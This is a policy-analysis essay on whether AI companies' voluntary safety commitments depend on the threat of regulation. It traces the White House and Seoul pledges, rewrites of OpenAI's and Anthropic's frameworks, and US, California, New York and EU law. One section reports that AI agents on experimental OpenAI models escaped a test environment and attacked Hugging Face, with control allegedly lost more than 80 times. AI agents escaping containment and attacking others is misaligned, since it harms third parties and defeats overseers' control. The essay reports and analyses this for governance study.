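Governments still seem to have mattered a great deal to the companies that published frameworks later. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published full frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 released theirs around the Paris summit of February 2025, as Wildeford reported from the event in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. They had accepted that deadline at Seoul. Wildeford thought that such pledges carry an implicit threat of government action, but only if governments keep paying attention.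 An invitation and a deadline may have been enough to move companies whose rivals already had frameworks, and that effect is difficult to separate from fear of a law.

The adoption of some commitments, but not all, therefore seems to have depended on the prospect of regulation. The joint pledge at the White House in July 2023 probably would not have happened without it, since the administration arranged the pledge as a step towards law. Anthropic would probably have written something like its Responsible Scaling Policy anyway, though perhaps later and in a form less suited as a template for legislation.

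### How well the companies kept the White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For example, nobody had defined what would count as "protecting children".

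The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The researchers doubted that the extra two months explained the gap, because both groups had over 15 months to publish something. They suspected that the commitments suited the first group's business better. That explanation seems right, because the administration had negotiated the text with the first seven companies, and some of the later ones hardly develop models of their own.

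Membership of the Frontier Model Forum separated high scorers from low scorers even more cleanly. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. Inflection, which signed in July 2023 but never joined the Forum, scored only 36.7%, like many of the companies that signed later. The Forum may help its members keep their promises, but they are also the largest or most safety-minded developers, with the most staff to write reports. A small part of the gap comes from the scoring itself, because companies earned one of the 30 points largely by belonging to the Forum.

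### Did the unprofitable promises do worst?

If companies neglect promises that bring no commercial return, they should score higher on promises that bring a larger one. The table lists some of the highest and lowest scores from Wang and colleagues, with a rough judgement of each promise's commercial value to the company.

| Promise | Score | Likely commercial return |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% | High |
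| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 83.9% (companies with such models) | Low to moderate |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% | Moderate |
| Protect model weights | about 17% | High |
| Share non-public information with government | 12.5% | Low |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0% | Low |

The top and bottom of the table fit the prediction. Every company told the public what its models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology's nature and limits.

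Companies scored higher on labeling AI-generated content than the prediction suggests. The eight companies with audio or image models averaged 83.9%. The average for all 16 companies was 92.2%, but that figure is misleading because companies without such models automatically received full marks. Many of the eight followed a common technical standard, and six sat on the committee that steers it. Companies may find it easy to keep a promise that brings them little direct return if their industry has already worked out how.

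Model weights are the clearest exception. Under the White House text, companies were to treat their weights as core intellectual property, but 11 of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting them, and none got full marks. The study gives the average score as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its main text, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies.

The most likely explanation is that the companies kept quiet about their security, not that they neglected it. A company loses little by announcing a prize for finding flaws, but a detailed account of its defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this, although they thought most companies could disclose more without harm, since at least one company had done so for each indicator. Some of the zeros also went to companies with few weights to protect. The score is therefore weak evidence that security was poor or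 that the prediction was wrong. A government with the right to inspect the companies could find out which ones had neglected security, but the pledges gave nobody that right.

A more serious limitation is that the White House commitments included no promise to hold back a finished model, so the study couldn't examine the kind of promise most likely to fail. A company could have scored 100% and still released a model that its own testers considered dangerous.

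The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed anything. The researchers' automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first pledge, so a company could earn points for things it was already doing. They didn't score companies that hadn't signed, though doing so might have shown how much developers would have done without the pledges. And they credited a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta earned the child-protection point because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

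Wang and colleagues recommended that companies in future report within six months what they had done about each pledge, partly to show whether they had changed their behaviour. Anthropic already ran a web page that matched its commitments to its actions, but this still relies on the company's own account. The evidence also ends in late 2024, when the administration that had obtained the promises was still in office, so the scores cover only company behaviour before the American threat receded.

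## What became of the commitments when the United States turned against regulation?

A new US administration opposed binding rules for AI from January 2025, so the sixteen months that followed are the nearest thing to a test of whether companies keep safety promises without a federal threat. Companies kept most of the promises that were easy to keep and made some new ones. But by February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both made some of their most demanding promises depend on what their rivals did. Competition probably explains this change at least as well as the loss of the threat does.

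### When the federal threat receded

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing federal agencies to find and undo actions taken under Biden's order that hindered American leadership in AI. In February, Vice President JD Vance warned the Paris summit against excessive regulation. Rost notes that the United States and Britain declined to sign its statement. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month. The United States also withdrew from joint testing with other countries' institutes.

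The threat of regulation had started to fade before Trump revoked Biden's order. Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, and Trump, whose party had promised to repeal the order, won the election in November. A well-informed company would have begun to see a federal law as less likely at least two months before the revocation.

Revoking Biden's order removed little regulation, because the order had only required developers to report on their largest models. It mainly freed companies from the prospect of stricter federal rules. They still faced regulation elsewhere, since the EU's AI Act was already in force, and California and New York passed their own laws before the end of 2025.

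### The Seoul deadline

The first commitment to come due was the promise 16 companies had made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025, three weeks after the revocation. Besides the five companies that published their first frameworks around then, Google DeepMind updated its framework and OpenAI reported on its progress, according to Wildeford. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with frameworks in March.

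A company that cared only about federal law could have safely ignored the deadline. But the companies had had nine months to write their frameworks, most of it under Biden, and finishing a nearly complete document takes little work. This episode shows that, for at least a few weeks after a threat recedes, companies will honor a promise that is easy to keep.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, assessed the quality of the frameworks and found that most of the 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to meet every part of the promise.

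The companies that missed the deadline seem to have felt little pressure to catch up. Four more companies had joined the original 16, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the 20 that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. A year after the summit, Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, still counted twelve companies with frameworks.

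The US turn against regulation poorly explains these gaps, because most of the missing companies are based elsewhere. Three are Chinese. Mistral, which is French, published no framework even though it faced the most advanced AI law in the world.

### Late reports and a dropped pledge

Companies had also promised to report publicly on what their new models could do, and in 2024 they kept this promise better than any other. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public, but didn't publish a model card, a short report on the model's abilities and safety tests, until about three weeks later. Google argued that an experimental release didn't need one yet. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise, which Google denied.

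xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report and published a model card six weeks later. Its framework was late too. The version it had published for Paris was a draft, which it had promised to replace within three months, but the replacement took six.

Google and xAI published the reports they had promised, but not at the same time as the models. A report costs very little compared with a model, but if the two have to come out together, unfinished tests can delay the launch. Publishing the report a few weeks later takes only some staff time. However, people who want to know whether a model is safe need the report before they start using it.

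In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, which it had made in 2018 after its staff protested against a Pentagon project. Wildeford reports that Google cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape, and that a contract with Israel had already cast doubt on the pledge in 2021. No threat of regulation had produced the pledge, so the fading of that threat can't easily explain why Google dropped it. The government was a possible customer, and keeping the pledge meant turning down its business.

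### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under the first version of its safety framework, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could continue developing a model only if that risk was "high" or below. OpenAI (2025) restated both limits on 7 February 2025 in its progress report for the Paris summit, two weeks after Executive Order 14179.

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its earlier commitments with those in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could, for example, help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promised not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level would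 create a new kind of threat, such as a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI would halt development of such a model until it had worked out what safeguards the model needed.

The new framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements for a kind of risk if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

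A reasonable argument for this is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once anyone can get help with a weapon from a rival's model. The conditions also make a race to the bottom less likely than critics might fear. Two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to remain stricter than the other. But a third company with almost no safeguards would let both weaken their safeguards nearly to its level, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met its conditions.

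Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. It also promised new reports on how well its safeguards worked.

OpenAI therefore weakened its promise about risky releases without dropping it. It also kept its written promise to halt at the Critical level, but said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level, so it could rewrite the promise before ever having to halt.

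### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic had made the best-known promise of this kind. In 2023 it wrote that its policy implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). It later described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It removed that language on 24 February 2026.

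Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, still commits the company to delaying a model in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and clearly no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic will wait until it is at least as safe as they are.

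These conditions leave out the most worrying situation, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. Anthropic no longer promises to wait in that situation, which is also when it would lose the most by waiting.

Anthropic also stopped promising to protect its future models from theft by hostile governments. It now recommends that level of security for the whole industry.

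Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. It had hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before the trials finished.

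Anthropic's next reason was "an anti-regulatory political climate". It wrote that governments had moved slowly and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Its last reason was that it might be unable to meet its higher safety standards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and thinks companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

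All three rested on an argument about competition. Anthropic wrote that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It admitted that this had not yet happened, so it gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

Company officials said much the same to journalists. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down on its own without regulators.

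Enterprise AI World's headline links the change to threats from the US Department of Defense. Such pressure would be the opposite of a regulatory threat, because the state would be pushing a company towards less restraint. But the timing is weak evidence of a link. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and needed its board's approval, so it had probably started the work well before that week.

Many people thought Anthropic had broken its word. thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now considered companies' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, also disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it, because they thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused and that it was better to admit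 this. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could have forced a pause.

The promise had always allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened this exception so that it could also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic did little to correct people who thought the promise was unconditional.

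### What Anthropic kept and added

Anthropic did keep a fairly expensive promise four months after the federal government turned against regulation. Its policy required stronger protections, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 the company decided it could no longer rule out that a model had this ability, and it introduced the protections. They included classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous material. Anthropic says it developed these to comply with its policy, at reasonable cost.

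Anthropic also made the standard slightly easier to meet that month. The security rules, which had already excluded theft by highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, now excluded theft by any sophisticated insider. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, rather than from a few employees stealing the model. That is plausible, but relaxing a rule just before having to follow it invites suspicion. Rost notes that outside observers thought the revision weakened several commitments and that nobody outside the company had the power to object.

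Anthropic kept or strengthened other promises. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to assess the risk of sabotage by any later model that was clearly more capable. It published the assessment for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its record of changes to the policy. Version 3.0 of the policy added a report every three to six months on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including unreleased models it uses internally if they pose significant additional risks. In April the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, the power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

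Anthropic also began publishing a list of safety goals. By April 2026 it had met two of them, launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on its data-retention policies. But it set the goals itself, grades its own progress, and says they are not hard commitments.

### Which promises gave way

The table sorts the main promises by what had happened to them by May 2026. The costs are rough judgements.

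| Promise | Outcome | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul signatories) | Kept by 12 of 20, not always in full | Low |
| Assess the risk of sabotage (Anthropic) | Kept | Low to moderate |
| Add ASL-3 protections (Anthropic) | Kept, after narrowing the security rules | Moderate |
| Publish safety reports for new models (Google, xAI) | Weakened: reports came late | Low, unless it delays a launch |
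| Require safeguards whatever rivals do (OpenAI) | Weakened | Potentially high |
| Halt development at the Critical level (OpenAI) | Kept on paper, untested | Very high |
| Avoid work on weapons and surveillance (Google) | Dropped | High |
| Secure future models against hostile states (Anthropic) | Reduced to a recommendation | Very high |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind (Anthropic) | Dropped, except in two situations | Very high |

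The experience of other industries suggested that companies would first give up promises that cost a lot and earn nothing. Google and Anthropic did abandon only expensive promises, and no company formally renounced a cheap one. The order fit the prediction less well, because in 2025 Google and xAI were already breaking cheaper promises by publishing reports late, well before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Companies may break cheap promises sooner because they can do so without announcing anything.

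A company with a large lead also loses less by holding back a model than a company with several close rivals does. Version 3.0 follows this pattern closely, since Anthropic still promises to wait when it would lose relatively little by doing so.

Outside assessments don't settle how much the federal turn against regulation mattered. Rost rated the companies' voluntary commitments "failing" on four of six tests drawn from political theory, including accountability and resilience, mostly because companies write their own rules and no outside body can punish them for breaking them. Both were equally true under Biden, so a bad rating in 2026 doesn't show that things had got worse. The Midas Project's assessment came less than a month after Trump signed his order, too early to show any gradual decline.

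### Telling the causes apart

Other things changed during the same months. More companies were building frontier models, and the models were getting close to the danger thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its systems would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm, which meant that its promises would soon start to constrain it. Any company would review its promises at that point, whoever was president. Meanwhile, new laws were arriving in Europe and some American states.

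The timing of OpenAI's clause about rivals doesn't show which of these causes led to it. OpenAI added the clause three months after the federal government turned against regulation, but competition was also growing and its models were becoming more dangerous. OpenAI restated its old limits in February, which suggests that it didn't react to Trump's order immediately, though a company needs time to rewrite a policy.

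Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, when Biden was still president and the election was three weeks away. The company was therefore already making its promises depend on its rivals before the federal threat collapsed, which suggests that competition was a cause in its own right. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the threat of regulation may already have weakened. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 two weeks earlier, and Congress had shown little sign of acting.

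Anthropic's 2026 explanation for its retreat is the most direct evidence that politics mattered. A company has a motive to blame the government for its own retreat, but the explanation is detailed and fits what Anthropic had said before. It describes a company that had hoped the government would eventually bind everyone else, not one that behaved well because it feared a law.

The earlier invented example of five companies in a race shows the difference. Each company loses 30 by keeping a promise if all of them keep it, and 15 more for every rival that doesn't. Suppose Anthropic gains 50 from its promise through the trust of staff and customers, and fears no penalty from any government. If a law makes all four rivals behave, Anthropic loses 30 by keeping the promise, so it keeps it. If no law comes and none of the rivals holds back, it would lose 90, so it drops the promise. In that case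 the promise ends because an expected law never came, even though no threat was holding Anthropic to it.

A national law might not save the promise either. If two of the four rivals were abroad and ignored the law, keeping the promise would cost 60, which is still too much.

So Anthropic's retreat supports the view that an expensive promise needs state action, but it doesn't quite support the usual claim about the shadow of hierarchy, that companies restrain themselves to avoid a law. That claim fits security against hostile states even less well. If RAND is right that companies can't achieve such security without help from national security agencies, threatening them with a law wouldn't produce it.

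New laws make the evidence harder to interpret, whichever answer it seems to support. Anthropic says that California, New York and the EU now require companies to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, so a company that was still publishing one in 2026 may only have been obeying the law. The same may be true of Anthropic's new risk reports, which Williams and Freund think broadly match what California and the EU's code of practice already expect. xAI published its overdue documents in August 2025, less than three weeks after the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect, so European law may have influenced the company more than its critics did.

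New laws could also have weakened promises that went further than the laws did, because companies could no longer forestall those laws. There is no direct evidence that this happened. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. OpenAI (2026) said that its older framework remained the foundation and included practices that go beyond the law. If companies keep the two kinds of document separate, outsiders can more easily see whether the voluntary commitments shrink.

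### Did the commitments hollow out or survive?

The case that the commitments were hollowed out is that companies weakened the promises that mattered most. A promise to hold back a dangerous model would prevent its release, while publishing a framework would not. Within thirteen months of the federal turn, both OpenAI and Anthropic had made their promises to hold back models depend on what rivals did. *The Voluntary Brake*, an essay by theaimonitor, argues that a commitment can weaken this way without vanishing, and that it does so just when it is most needed. The companies also replaced some firm promises with goals that they can hardly break, so a count of promises kept would miss the change.

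Most of the commitments, however, lasted more than a year after the threat of federal regulation receded, and several companies published their first frameworks only after that. Anthropic introduced costly protections in May 2025, when no American law required them and the federal government was hostile to regulation. The promises to hold back models already had exceptions before the election. The Biden administration had never tried to make companies pause, so the Trump administration could hardly have removed that threat. Before 2025, no company had shown that it would keep such a promise when doing so was expensive.

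Two decisions by Anthropic are the best guide. It kept its promise to add protections in May 2025, but dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. The federal government opposed regulation both times, so its attitude can't explain the difference. The burden on the company can, because one company could bear the protections alone, while a pause might have lost it its place at the frontier. This is strong evidence against the claim that voluntary commitments generally collapse once the domestic threat of regulation recedes.

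The United States' turn against regulation is much weaker evidence about whether the most expensive promises depend on a threat of regulation. Anthropic might have kept its promise to pause if Congress had been about to pass a law that would bind its competitors too. Testing this would require a company that had a dangerous model, close rivals and a government ready to act, and no company was in that position while the federal threat was strong.

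## Has the state threat gone, or has it changed form?

By December 2026, frontier developers faced more state power than they ever had under Biden. California could fine them for breaking their own safety frameworks, New York was about to gain the same power, and the European Commission could impose much larger fines. The Trump administration, which still opposed regulation, had interfered with new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

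So the threat has changed form. But voluntary restraint can't prevent a law that already exists, and outsiders can't tell what a developer must do to keep federal officials from stepping in. Much of the new power therefore constrains companies without rewarding the restraint that a shadow of hierarchy is supposed to produce.

### How two states turned promises into duties

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's legislators tried again with a milder bill, SB 53. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and two technology trade groups among its opponents. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

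The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. In the framework, the company must explain how it sets its danger thresholds, when it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

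The law requires a developer to publish a safety report no later than the day it releases a new model. Publishing reports as late as Google and xAI did in 2025 could now be illegal. But sharing a model mainly so that others can evaluate it doesn't count as a release, so a company might still argue that an "experimental" version doesn't need a report.

SB 53 doesn't require any particular level of safety. Each company chooses its own thresholds and can loosen them, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, when the law was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in SB 53 required it to keep it. The law may discourage ambitious promises, because a company can be fined for breaking a strict framework but not for writing a weak one. Companies can avoid some of the risk of fines by keeping a separate document for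 legal purposes, as OpenAI does.

California's legislators openly built on what companies were already doing. They wrote in the law's preamble that the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. In the formal models, voluntary restraint makes a law less likely because the law would achieve less, but here restraint by some companies gave legislators a ready-made standard to impose on the rest.

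New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026, bringing the law close to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules. Large developers must file a statement with this office before they operate a frontier model in the state. The statement mostly covers ownership and contact details, so the requirement is closer to registration than licensing.

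Legislative threats can take years to carry out, and an office that can write rules can act faster. But the New York office is only allowed to implement the law and ask for more information. It could quickly demand a new kind of report, but it couldn't order a company to hold back a model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
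| Computing threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations for presumed systemic risk |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

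Both states reduced their fines. The California Legislature cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing SB 53. New York's original fines were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can be fined, and a much smaller share for the leading companies. It might persuade a company to publish a report on time, but probably not to give up a valuable product.

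SB 53 also depends on someone noticing a violation. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it launched a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A year earlier, such a dispute would have affected only OpenAI's reputation. Now the state attorney general, but nobody else, could take it to court.

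### An attack that SB 53 didn't cover

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report this to the state. KQED explained that the law requires reports only of incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

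California sued OpenAI anyway in November, under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies after assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it gave investigators little more than redacted messages and already public material. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

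The Florida Attorney General's Office had already sued OpenAI and Altman over harm to ChatGPT's users. It also relied on a general law, the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

These suits show that a voluntary promise can have legal consequences even if no AI law requires it, because a company that makes a promise and quietly ignores it may be misleading the public. That gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer. If OpenAI had said nothing about its testing, California couldn't accuse it of misleading the public about that testing, although the nuisance claim would remain.

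The attack also made stricter laws more likely. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A company that expects a new law has good reason to help write it, so the request doesn't show that OpenAI had changed its mind about regulation in general. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Mission Local that the critics of SB 1047 had been wrong.

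In September, Wiener and two legislators from New York and Illinois called on the leading companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). This comes close to a textbook shadow of hierarchy, because Wiener and Alex Bores, the New York legislator, had already got AI laws passed, so the companies had good reason to expect more legislation from them if no pact appeared. But a state's legislators can threaten only what their own state can enforce, and a pact would be most useful for what SB 53 leaves out, such as holding back dangerous models.

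### Washington's attempts to block state laws

Congress could pass a national law that displaces the state laws altogether, which is called federal pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Later that year, supporters tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

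President Trump then acted alone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an act of Congress, or pressure the state in some other way, such as by withholding money.

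The order still weakens the state laws, because a company that expects a court or Congress to strike down SB 53 has less reason to spend money complying with it. The company also has less reason to take threats to tighten the law seriously. But companies also had reason to worry that any national law Congress passed to replace the state laws might be stricter than SB 53, especially after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

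The order also put the states under threat from the federal government. The main objection in the order was that companies would face 50 different sets of rules, and New York then made its law almost the same as California's. Hochul's stated reason was that the original bill was too vague, and she and the legislature had agreed on changes by the time she signed it. Even so, two states with nearly identical laws are harder to accuse of creating a patchwork. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren described local officials around Los Angeles who had a similar reason to settle matters among themselves.

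### Europe's larger penalties

The European Union has the strongest powers that any legislature has written for frontier AI. The AI Act's duties, which include documenting every general-purpose model, have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not punish violations until August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine developers, up to a maximum of $600 million for a company with worldwide revenue of $20 billion.

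A company can avoid the EU AI Act only by staying out of Europe. Meta refused to sign the code of practice in 2025, but the Act's duties still apply to it. The Act does leave some room for voluntary restraint, because the Commission must take into account what a company promised under the code when it decides how large a fine to impose.

The Commission's power to withdraw a model is the closest thing in any of these laws to an enforceable promise to hold back. It works well against a company that wants European customers, but does much less about a model used only inside a company's own laboratories. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face while the models behind them were still unreleased. Because the Act is already in force, it also gives companies little reason to make promises that go beyond it, in Europe or elsewhere.

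### How Washington began to control releases

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre noted that the order explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security pointed out that the order couldn't lawfully have created one, because it invoked no statute that would allow it.

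Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Anthropic presumably withdrew the models from everyone because it couldn't reliably check each user's nationality. The models returned on 1 July.

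For two weeks it was unclear whether the government had singled Anthropic out. Then OpenAI confirmed that it would release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reported that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration and said that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from OpenAI's announcement that the policy applied to the whole industry.

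Commentators with quite different politics agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order an involuntary licensing regime in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* described the framework as voluntary "in name only". Lawfare, a legal publication, reached a similar conclusion in October.

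"Licensing" is not quite the right word for it. A licensing authority normally publishes its conditions, and an applicant who meets them can expect a licence. The administration, however, reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it.

### Does federal discretion reward caution?

A threat of state regulation supports self-governance only if a company can make intervention less likely by behaving well. Officials seem to have acted out of concern about security, but fearing what a model can do is different from judging how carefully its developer has behaved. If officials intervene whenever a model is powerful enough, a company is safest staying slightly behind its rivals, and its spending on safeguards may make no difference to whether they intervene.

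In the earlier illustration, a promise that cost 30 was worth 40 because it cut the chance of a mandate costing 100 from 50% to 10%. Suppose the penalty is instead a forced withdrawal, and officials look mostly at capability. A careful company may then still face a 45% chance of withdrawal, so its promise is worth only 5, even though the government is more willing to intervene than before.

Officials could fix this by telling companies what would satisfy them, but they have said very little in public. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in particular companies without clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system arbitrary and noted that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though not in this way.

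Uncertainty might still produce some restraint. Lyon and Maxwell found that companies can do more when they don't know how much will satisfy their opponents. But a company that has to guess will try to please officials in general, which could mean hiring well-connected lobbyists instead of more safety testers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that an administration that controls a laboratory's access to revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety.

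Companies also have little hope of challenging these decisions. American export-control law exempts most decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review, so a company would mainly have to argue that officials had violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers under the statute. A lawsuit could also take much longer than the 19 days that Anthropic's models were unavailable, and the company would still need the goodwill of the same officials for its next model. OpenAI objected to the process but complied.

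Discretionary control has one clear advantage over the voluntary commitments, which is that companies don't have to trust their rivals to wait. By early 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had made their promises to hold back dangerous models depend on what their rivals did. The government delayed or limited new models from both companies within a month. However, this was direct state control rather than the shadow of hierarchy. It shows that a state can make companies hold back a finished model, but not that companies will do so by themselves because the state might intervene.

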